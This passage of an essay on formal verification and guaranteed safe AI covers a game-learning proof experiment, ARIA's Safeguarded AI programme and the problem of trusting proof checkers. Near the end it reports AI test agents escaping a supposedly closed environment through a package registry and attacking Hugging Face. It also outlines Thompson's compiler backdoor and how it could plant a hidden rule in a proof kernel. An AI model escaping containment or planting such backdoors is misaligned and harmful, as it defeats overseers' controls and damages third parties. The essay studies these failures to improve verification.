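With ε = 1%, this is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. They therefore suggest certifying a system only for a short period, after which it has to pass again or move to a safe state. They also want monitors that compare the world with the model while the system runs, and a trustworthy backup that can take over, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

### Theorems about rules learned from a game

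An experiment from autumn 2026 shows how proofs fare when the world model comes from an AI. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built a system, AWM, that learns the rules of an unfamiliar game and then proves theorems about them in Lean. They used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games that tell the player neither the rules nor the goal. AWM uses a language model as its agent and works in three stages:

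1. The agent plays, and writes its guesses about the rules as small Python programs. A program checks every guess against every recorded move. If a guess fails, the agent has to revise or withdraw it before it may play on.
2. The agent combines the guesses into a smaller set of objects and rules, while tests make sure that the new rules still reject the wrong moves that the old ones rejected.
3. It writes the rules in Lean and proves what they imply.

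In one game, the player presses buttons to move coloured tiles into slots of the same colour. The agent replaced its eleven guesses about four kinds of button with the single rule that a button only rearranges the tiles. When the researchers recoloured the only yellow tile, the agent could prove that the level was now impossible to win, because a yellow slot needs a yellow tile and rearranging tiles never changes the number of each colour. That number is an invariant, like the even number in the first example of this kind.

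The main test used another game, in which a block moves around a grid, casts spells and must reach an exit. Each move or click uses one unit, completing a spell uses one more, fuel restores ten, and the winning move uses none. Pan and colleagues altered two levels and exhaustively searched the game's program for the way to win that used the fewest units, which was 19 on one level and 36 on the other. They then gave the player 18 and 35 units, so neither level could be won.

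AWM, running on Claude Opus 5.5, had three runs on each level, with up to eight attempts per run. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on their own had the same number of runs and attempts, and had coding tools that let them build simulators and search.

| | AWM | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Runs that claimed the level was impossible | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Runs with a Lean proof of this under the learned rules | 6 | 0 | 0 |
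| Right minimum cost at first | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Right minimum cost after a hint | 6 | 1 | 2 |

To prove a lower bound on the cost of winning, AWM can use a function V that gives each state w a number. Lean checks that V(w) ≤ cost of the move + V(w′) for every legal move from w to w′, and that V is at most 0 wherever the game is won. Adding up these inequalities along any winning sequence shows that V at the start is at most the total cost. If V is 19 at the start, no sequence can win at a cost of 18, even one the agent never tried. The search that finds V doesn't have to be trustworthy, and neither does the search for the multipliers in a Farkas certificate.

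All six proofs were valid, but two gave the wrong minimum cost because the learned rules were wrong. On the first level, one run proved a minimum of 20 when the true figure was 19. Its rules omitted the fact that the block collects fuel by growing onto it. On the second level, one run proved a minimum of 47 when the true figure was 36. A shot had failed because of the terrain, and the agent had concluded that shots have a limited range.

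In these two runs, Pan and colleagues told the agent only that a win using fewer units existed. Within four more attempts, the agent found each mistake by experimenting and proved new bounds of 19 and 37. They treat 37 as correct because the agent counted one unit for the winning move, and nobody can observe on an unwinnable level that this move uses none. This is a fair way to grade the agent's reasoning, but the repaired theorem, taken literally, still implies that 36 units are not enough, when in fact 36 are enough.

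None of these errors changed the verdict, since both levels were impossible with the budgets given, but they would have mattered with slightly larger budgets. If "winning" meant causing an accident, both faulty models would have made the world look safer than it was, because they left out something that could happen, and the proofs based on them would have had the same flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that a model should allow too much rather than too little guards against this, but an agent that learns from its own experience cannot easily know what it has left out. Pan and colleagues also cite work by Javier Aguilar Martín in which a learned model got every sampled move right and still lost because it lacked a key rule.

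The hint is the least realistic part of the experiment. The researchers had searched the game's program, so they knew a more efficient win existed. They used the same program to check that five of the six proofs also hold for the real game. Nobody has such a program for a power grid or a city, where an accident may be the first sign that a model understates the risk.

An experiment by Pan and colleagues supports the claim that explicit assumptions are easier to correct. They planted one false rule in a model of a game and asked Claude to find a move on which the model and the game differed. On one level of the game, Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when given only the model and its proof, and in 29 of 42 when also given a list of the rules that the proof used. Telling Claude which rule was false raised the number of successes only to 30.

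The results also provide some support for monitoring. When the researchers changed the rules of a third game, the learned model rejected all 4,031 recorded moves as inconsistent. But the change was conspicuous, because each click now altered at least 110 cells of the screen instead of 38. The evidence is also limited to deterministic games with separate moves and immediate feedback, and the impossibility test covers only two levels of one game.

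### Can anyone model the physical world?

The objection that the physical world is hard to model exactly predates this experiment. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares guaranteed safe AI with the computer models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in buildings and bridges. Those models are approximations. Guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond them by adding a formal specification, and its proponents hope for strong proofs.

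Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to support their position. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this with approximate models and large safety margins, so the example fits Dickson's comparison at least as well.

They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. This is right, but it quickly weakens the guarantee, as the water tank example shows. Another is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a proof of safety has to cover everything that could go wrong. Even if the AI had such a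 model, an auditor could make little use of it while it was hidden in the network's weights.

The third reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems to be the best of the three replies. It is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't justify calling the result guaranteed.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. Kang and Kim recommend the same for programs. This approach works well for anything people build from scratch, but it helps less with parts of the world that nobody designed, such as weather and pedestrians.

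A proof that each self-driving car avoids collisions would not rule out someone hacking many of them to block roads and demand a ransom. Omohundro therefore wants formal models at several levels, and thinks manufacturers will have to supply machine-checkable certificates for all of them. Each new level adds another model that could be wrong. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says that proofs provide assurance that the implementation matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

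### Nobody has a formal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. For example, a specification might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

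A measurable stand-in for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail once a capable system optimises for it. This is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people or machines start aiming for it. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because most kinds of data fit many different sets of preferences, however much data there is. A very cautious specification avoids these problems, but a system may be able to meet it only by doing nothing.

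Their main answer is to start with systems whose safety is easier to define than harm in general. For example, one can specify that a self-driving car as a whole must not hit anyone, even though nobody can specify what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Their other examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These specifications are useful but fall far short of "cause no harm", because an AI that meets all of them could still persuade someone to do something terrible.

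Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the AI should do. This is only partly true, because developers can train a model on people's ratings without writing down a definition of good behaviour, though they don't then claim to have proved anything about the model.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also expected AI to help write specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that AI translations from ordinary language into formal rules are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. Checking a plan against a wrong rule gives false assurance, as does proving a misstated theorem.

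The survey also gives a reason to doubt that checking actions one at a time is enough. In one study, a monitor blocked most of the individually unsafe actions that agents attempted while carrying out transactions with software tools, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

### Checking the output instead of the network

Proofs about fixed neural networks are feasible only for small ones, far smaller than large language models. This limit matters less for guaranteed safe AI because the certificate can be about the AI's output rather than the network itself. If an AI proposes pump settings for a waterworks, the proof has to show that those settings are safe in the model of the waterworks.

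Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be easier to understand than a network that acts well in that world, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a good chess program. AWM is a small example. Its models of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games have a median of six object types and ten rules, far fewer than the parameters of the language model that learned them.

An AI can also write ordinary software that does the job, together with a proof, so that no neural network has to run. In 2024, proofs about even fairly simple software took a lot of specialised human work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would soon do most of it. This part of their plan has advanced faster than almost any other. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, Smith (2026) reports that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Claude to prove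 security properties of the libraries' compiled code.

Those proofs also rely on a world model, but a modest one. Pan and colleagues point out that the proofs hold relative to a formal description of the processor. People designed the processor and wrote a manual for it, and anyone can test the description against the chip. The proofs are real progress on the verifier, but they do little to show that anyone can write a good model of a hospital.

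Some researchers dispute that large models are beyond the reach of verification. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote abstract from a programming languages conference, describes methods for certifying properties of chatbots, such as the risk of catastrophic conversations. These methods are meant to give guarantees that generalise better than benchmarks or testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Such guarantees would be valuable, though weaker than a proof that covers every conversation.

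*Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists five desirable properties of a method for agents: it should be sound, be complete, work at scale, connect its formal terms to what they mean in reality, and leave the agent useful. No current method has all five. Only runtime monitoring has a track record in real products, and its guarantees extend just one or a few steps ahead.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

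The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started it and was its first director. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets an output through only if it has a proof.

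Part of the appeal of guaranteed safe AI from the beginning was that it could support agreements between countries. Dalrymple and colleagues compare its certificates with the inspections behind nuclear treaties, which let governments that distrust each other confirm compliance.

In November 2025, ARIA changed course. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, is now the programme's director. In its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that ARIA did so because AI had improved faster than expected and an early international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by making formal proofs much cheaper and more widely usable.

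| | Plan of 2024 | Plan of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for models, specifications and proofs | first technical area | first technical area, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | second technical area, with £18 million for fine-tuning models | cancelled; the £18 million went to the tools |
| Applications | third technical area | second technical area, now open to pure cybersecurity projects |
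| Wider aim | consensus on gatekeepers | a more resilient society |

Ammann does not explain why faster progress made the fine-tuning unnecessary. Presumably general-purpose models were learning to write proofs without ARIA's help, and the results of 2026 suggest that forgoing the fine-tuning was a good decision.

The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents. One project is a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Another is a database that stores a theorem only if a proof comes with it. For neural networks that control physical equipment, Ammann hopes to use certificates that are themselves neural networks. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number keeps falling as the system runs, as a pendulum's energy does with friction, the system must settle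 down. Finding such a function by hand is impractical for a complicated system, but a network can learn one, and checking it is much easier than finding it.

Ammann expects that once AI writes most of the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds ways for people to draft and audit them, and research on who should decide which risks are acceptable. It also addresses how an organisation that receives a certificate from another can have good reason to believe that the proof is about the system actually in use.

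The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. One test system was a helicopter that carries people. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, for example, she suggests that the goal may have to shift from proving that a model is correct to proving that it is consistent. This is sensible, though a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

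At about the same time, in late 2025, the newsletter on guaranteed safe AI also turned explicitly towards AI security, as its issue *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) announced. ARIA has also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" listing to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", according to its *Funded projects*.

Cybersecurity is a reasonable place to begin, because it is urgent and the world model is mostly a description of computers. But success there would be little evidence that the hardest part of the 2024 proposal would work, which was to let a powerful AI act on the physical world behind a gatekeeper. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann had not yet decided whether to hold another call for applications before then. She also lists the assumption that the most advanced models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030, which could fail in the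 meantime. A checker can reject a false proof from a deceptive model, but people also want these models to help write the specifications, and a proof checker would not detect a specification that misstates what users need.

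## Where the chain of checkers stops

Anyone who accepts a certificate relies on the program that checked it, and a sceptic can ask what makes that program reliable. con-leche, for instance, comes with a proof of its own correctness, but other kernels had to check that proof. One can put the worry as an argument:

1. Relying on a certificate requires relying on its checker.
2. Relying on a checker requires a certificate that the checker is correct.
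3. Every certificate needs a checker.

A chain of checkers either never ends, loops back on itself, or stops at something that has no certificate. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) uses this regress as one of its main objections to AI-written proofs.

Relying on a certificate requires relying on its checker, but the checker only has to be right about that certificate. Lean's official kernel contained several soundness bugs before July 2026, yet there is little reason to doubt the ordinary proofs it accepted then. Every certificate needs a checker, but the checker can be a person, such as someone who traces an odd cycle through a graph with a pencil. Many certificates can also share one checker, so the chain doesn't grow with every new proof.

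The weak premise is that relying on a checker requires a certificate. People can have good reasons to rely on a program that has not been formally proved correct. For example, they may have read its code or tested whether it rejects false proofs. These reasons are not conclusive, but the premise has no certificate either, so by its own standard nobody could rely on it. In practice, the chain always stops at something uncertified, and some stopping places are much better than others.

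### A checker small enough to read

De Bruijn wanted the chain to stop at a program that people can read, and Appel's trusted base of about 2,700 lines showed that this is possible for a simple logic. But careful readers miss mistakes. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) gives the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had more reason to study that proof closely than most people have to study a few thousand lines of C.

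Users who haven't read the program also have to trust those who have. People read source code, but the computer runs the machine code that a compiler made from it.

### Several independent checkers

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1 in 100 false proofs. If their failures are independent, both accept the same false proof in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures are shared, perhaps because both programmers misunderstood the same rule. Then 1 in 1,000 false proofs gets past both checkers for that reason alone. The remaining failures coincide by chance in about 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008 of cases, which hardly changes the total. A third checker with the same misunderstanding barely helps:

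| Checkers | False proofs that pass if all failures are independent | If a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Shared failures are common. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers implement the same specification, then ran the programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler suggests that some parts of a specification may be harder for everyone. The rules for nested inductive types are probably one of those harder parts in Lean.

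When two checkers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese team that published contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an object in topology. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third team then reached the American result with a different proof. Disagreements about a formal proof should be easier to settle, because people can find the exact step that one checker accepts and the other rejects.

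The rates in the table are for false proofs that turn up by chance, but an attacker can search for one that passes. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both checkers, 30,000 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of success. If the checkers share a tenth of their failures, about 2,800 attempts give the same chance.

An attacker can also put two unrelated tricks into one proof. The false Collatz proof used one bug to get past Lean's official kernel and another to get past an old copy of nanoda, so the two programs didn't need to share a bug. Adding checkers still makes the attack harder, because one checker without an exploitable bug is enough to stop it.

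### What a safety proof needs from its theory

A checker that makes no mistakes shows that a statement has a proof in some theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules. The statement could still be false if T is faulty. For the claim that a program P is safe, Kang and Kim show that it is enough for T to be consistent:

1. Suppose that T proves that P is safe, but P is in fact unsafe.
2. Then there is an input x on which P violates its specification after some number of steps s.
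3. Running P on x for s steps is a finite calculation, and T can prove the result of any such calculation. So T also proves that P violates its specification.
4. T therefore proves both that P is safe and that it is not, which makes T inconsistent.

This works because one run is enough to refute a safety claim. Other claims need more than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove that a program will eventually finish when it never does. For example, a Turing machine can search for a contradiction in the ZF axioms and halt only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But then ZF with the added axiom "ZF is inconsistent" is also consistent, and it proves that the machine halts.

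Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents T from proving its own consistency, provided that T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. In outline:

1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G".
2. If T proved G, it would also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. So T would be inconsistent.
3. If T is consistent, it therefore doesn't prove G.
4. T is strong enough to contain this reasoning, so it proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G". The last part is G itself.
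5. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G, and by line 2 it would be inconsistent.

A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes how John Harrison used the full logic of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel, to prove that the logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent. To prove that the full logic is consistent, he had to assume a larger universe of sets. These proofs can reveal a badly stated rule, but someone who doubts the original logic has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger one.

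Kang and Kim grant that this regress has no end, but they point out that each new program needs a new safety claim, while every proof in T relies on the same claim that T is consistent. Mathematicians have studied consistency claims for a century. Resting many proofs on one well-studied assumption is an improvement, even if nobody can prove that assumption without making another.

### A checker that certifies itself

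Con-leche accepts the proof of its own correctness, but this is weak evidence that it is correct. The same problem arises for theories. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a proof in a theory T that T is consistent would show that T is inconsistent.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 how little a theory can say in its own favour. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement A,

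if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

So T can prove that it is reliable about A only if it already proves A, and then the proof of reliability adds nothing. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves "if T proves A, then A", and let U be T with the extra axiom "A is false".

1. Since A is false in U, U proves that T does not prove A.
2. If T does not prove A, adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction. So U proves that U is consistent.
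3. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent.
4. Since adding "A is false" to T causes a contradiction, T proves A.

These theorems still allow a checker to accept a proof that its own program follows the rules of T. That claim is about a program, and it doesn't imply that everything T proves is true. Milawa, a proof checker by Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen, relies on this. It starts with a small checker and extends it in stages, proving each time that the extended checker accepts only theorems that the previous one could have proved. Every later checker then depends on the first one, so Davis and Myreen used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa is sound.

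Mario Carneiro's Metamath Zero extends the idea towards the processor. Abrahamsson reported in 2022 that Carneiro had described both Metamath Zero's proof rules and the instructions of ordinary PC processors inside Metamath Zero itself, but had not yet connected the two by a proof.

### Acceptance by a community

According to De Millo and colleagues, mathematicians believed theorems because of a social process long before there were programs to check them. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers who find it convincing put it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other work. Each new proof of a theorem and each successful use adds to people's confidence in it. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 there were more than fifty.

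De Millo and colleagues concluded that the formal verification of programs was "bound to fail", because nobody would want to read long, dull proofs about programs that kept changing. They predicted that even an automatic verifier, if someone built one, would never verify a real program. Later proofs about compilers, an operating-system kernel and widely used libraries have refuted that prediction.

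Their account explains well how theorems gain acceptance, but a community is not an especially safe place for the chain to stop. The community accepted Kempe's flawed proof, and its attention is limited. They cite an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone else ignored.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied to De Millo and colleagues in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that they had made excellent observations but had framed a false choice. The choice was between sensible engineering without any verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held. Lamport is right that people don't have to choose. Nobody reads 17 million lines of Lean, but people do read, test and attack the kernels that check them. People now apply the social process to the checkers, definitions and theorem statements, which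 are much shorter than the proofs.

### Thompson's compiler attack

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a checker could contain malicious code even if a community has read its source code and found no mistakes. The usual C compiler is itself written in C, so an existing compiled copy has to translate each new version of the compiler's source code.

As a result, a compiled compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source. Thompson's harmless example is the code \v, which stands for the vertical tab character. The first time, a programmer has to write in the compiler's source that \v means character number 11. Once the new compiler is installed, the programmer can change the source to define \v as \v, because the compiled copy already translates it as 11. The number is then gone from the source, but every later version of the compiler still uses it.

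The attack uses the same trick:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the program that handles logins, it adds a secret password that works for every account.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes again.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
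4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

Anyone who now compiles the clean source with the official compiler gets a compiler with both changes. Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, reports that Thompson actually carried out the attack at his workplace. A colleague noticed because a bug made the compiler one byte larger each time it compiled itself.

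A corrupted compiler could do the same to a proof checker. It could recognise the source of a proof kernel and add a rule that accepts any proof containing a secret marker. Neither reading the kernel's source nor proving a theorem about it would reveal the extra rule.

Wheeler's dissertation studies a defence called *diverse double-compiling*, which Henry Spencer had proposed in a short online post in 1998. In the simplest case, a supplier provides a compiler A and its source s, and says that A is the result of compiling s with a compiler built from the same source. To test this, the user needs a second, unrelated compiler B:

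1. Compile s with B. Call the result X.
2. Compile s again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But if A has no hidden change, both behave as s describes, so they translate the same source in the same way, and Y should be identical to A. If A contains a hidden change and B does not, neither X nor Y contains it, so Y differs from A.

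Wheeler proved that the method works if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, B translates s correctly, and the computers and programs used for the test don't interfere with it. B doesn't need to be fast or suitable for everyday use. Wheeler also tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler in everyday industrial use.

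Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's result doesn't count against this method, even though the method also relies on two different programs, because only one input matters here, the compiler's source. B would also have to contain the same elaborate trap as A, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. This is convincing as a defence against Thompson's attack, but the comparison can still succeed if both compilers make the same ordinary mistake when they translate s. A successful comparison also shows only that the compiled program matches the source, not that the source is harmless.

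### A proof that reaches the machine code

Another answer to Thompson is to prove the checker correct in the form in which it runs. con-leche's proof covers only its source code, while the proof assistant Candle, a verified clone of HOL Light, has a proof that extends to the machine code. The proof has four main parts:

1. The kernel's rules lead only to statements that are valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses.
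2. Whatever commands a user types, Candle can produce theorems only through the kernel.
3. The developers ran a compiler called CakeML step by step inside HOL4. The result is a theorem that Candle's source compiles to one particular sequence of machine instructions.
4. A proof about CakeML shows that the compiled program behaves as the source describes, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.

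Together, these imply that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, as *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) describes. An ordinary compiler has no opportunity to insert anything into that code. To do damage, a trap like Thompson's would have to corrupt HOL4 itself so that it accepted a false theorem about Candle.

The proof covers only what the kernel prints on a special output channel. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that, by default, this output goes to the same place as the program's ordinary output. A malicious script could presumably print a line that only looks like a theorem, so a user who runs other people's scripts should send the kernel's output elsewhere. The code that passes the output on is an ordinary C file, and installing Candle requires an ordinary C compiler.

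Users also have to trust HOL4, which checked the proof, and assume that the computer loads Candle's machine code correctly and executes it according to the formal description. Thompson pointed out that someone could hide malicious code in a processor's *microcode*, the instructions inside the chip that carry out machine code, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

### Four conditions for real safety

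A theorem about machine code is about a mathematical description of a processor, and no proof can show that a physical chip fits that description. The philosopher James Fetzer made this point in a 1988 article that caused a long dispute and was reprinted in *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 2001). In his view, proofs can establish facts about abstract machines, but learning how a physical computer behaves requires observation.

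In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) summarizes Fetzer's article as claiming that program verification is impossible and that the US government should therefore stop funding it. Ladkin replies that every program provably meets a specification that is always true. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but meeting such a specification gives no information about what the computer will do. Fetzer later insisted that verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics. This wording is more useful because applied mathematics always depends on assumptions that someone has to test.

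Kang and Kim list four conditions under which an accepted proof of safety guarantees that the deployed system is safe:

| Condition | What happens if it fails | How people can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs in T. | It may accept a "proof" that proves nothing. | Read it, compare it with other checkers, or prove it correct. |
| T is consistent. | A valid proof may lead to a false statement. | Look for contradictions, or prove consistency in a stronger theory. |
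| The formal definition of safety means what people intend. | The proof may be about the wrong property. | Read the definitions and try them on examples. |
| The deployed system can do nothing that the model leaves out. | The proof may be about the wrong system. | Compare the model with the real system. |

The first two conditions are precise "for every" statements, like safety itself, so a proof can support them. The other two concern what people want and how the world works. De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one must be informal, and that is still true. Most proofs can share the same checker, theory and basic definitions, but people have to test the fourth condition for each deployed system.

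Kang and Kim illustrate this with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Only its package registry, the server that supplied the agents with software, had internet access, and that access was limited. The agents escaped through the registry, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Earlier tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but an attacker could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof that nothing could escape the environment described in the tests would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped the real one.

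### Does checking only move the problem of trust?

DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 article, wrote their polemic after OpenAI released its 722 papers. They argue that automation has hidden the need for trust behind layers of software rather than removed it. In their account, a mathematician who accepts a Lean-checked result has to trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, Lean's compiler and the people who wrote the kernel.

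The model's reasoning does not belong on this list, since Lean checks the finished proof. The translation belongs there only for the theorem's statement, which somebody has to read. DeMillo and Lipton are right to include the compiler and the kernel, and to cite Thompson's attack.

Checking a proof still requires trust, but that trust is usually better justified. Without a checker, someone who accepts a 17-million-line proof has to trust the person and the AI that wrote it, then decide again whether to trust whoever wrote the next one. A checker lets them rely on the same few programs and rules for both proofs. Those programs and rules are also much smaller than the proofs, and other people can spend years looking for flaws in them.

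DeMillo and Lipton warn that this concentrates the risk, because one false theorem in a shared library could undermine everything that depends on it. The danger is serious, but the concentration also makes repairs easier, because rechecking the stored proofs with a repaired kernel shows which ones no longer pass. When an ordinary published lemma turns out to be false, people have to work out by hand which later results relied on it.

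Some of their evidence is weak. They mention that OpenAI withdrew and revised several papers because of errors, but do not say whether any of those papers had a Lean proof. They blame the Collatz episode on blind spots that Lean's kernel and nanoda shared, although the two bugs were unrelated. They write that formal provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems, but Lean's kernels accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same month, November 2026.

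They make a stronger case about usefulness. A formal proof that nobody can read may show that a theorem is true without giving anyone an idea to use elsewhere. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not convinced himself by studying the argument. The same is true of most people who accept such a result. But a doubter can recheck a Lean certificate, unlike an expert's word. A mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true still needs an explanation written for people.
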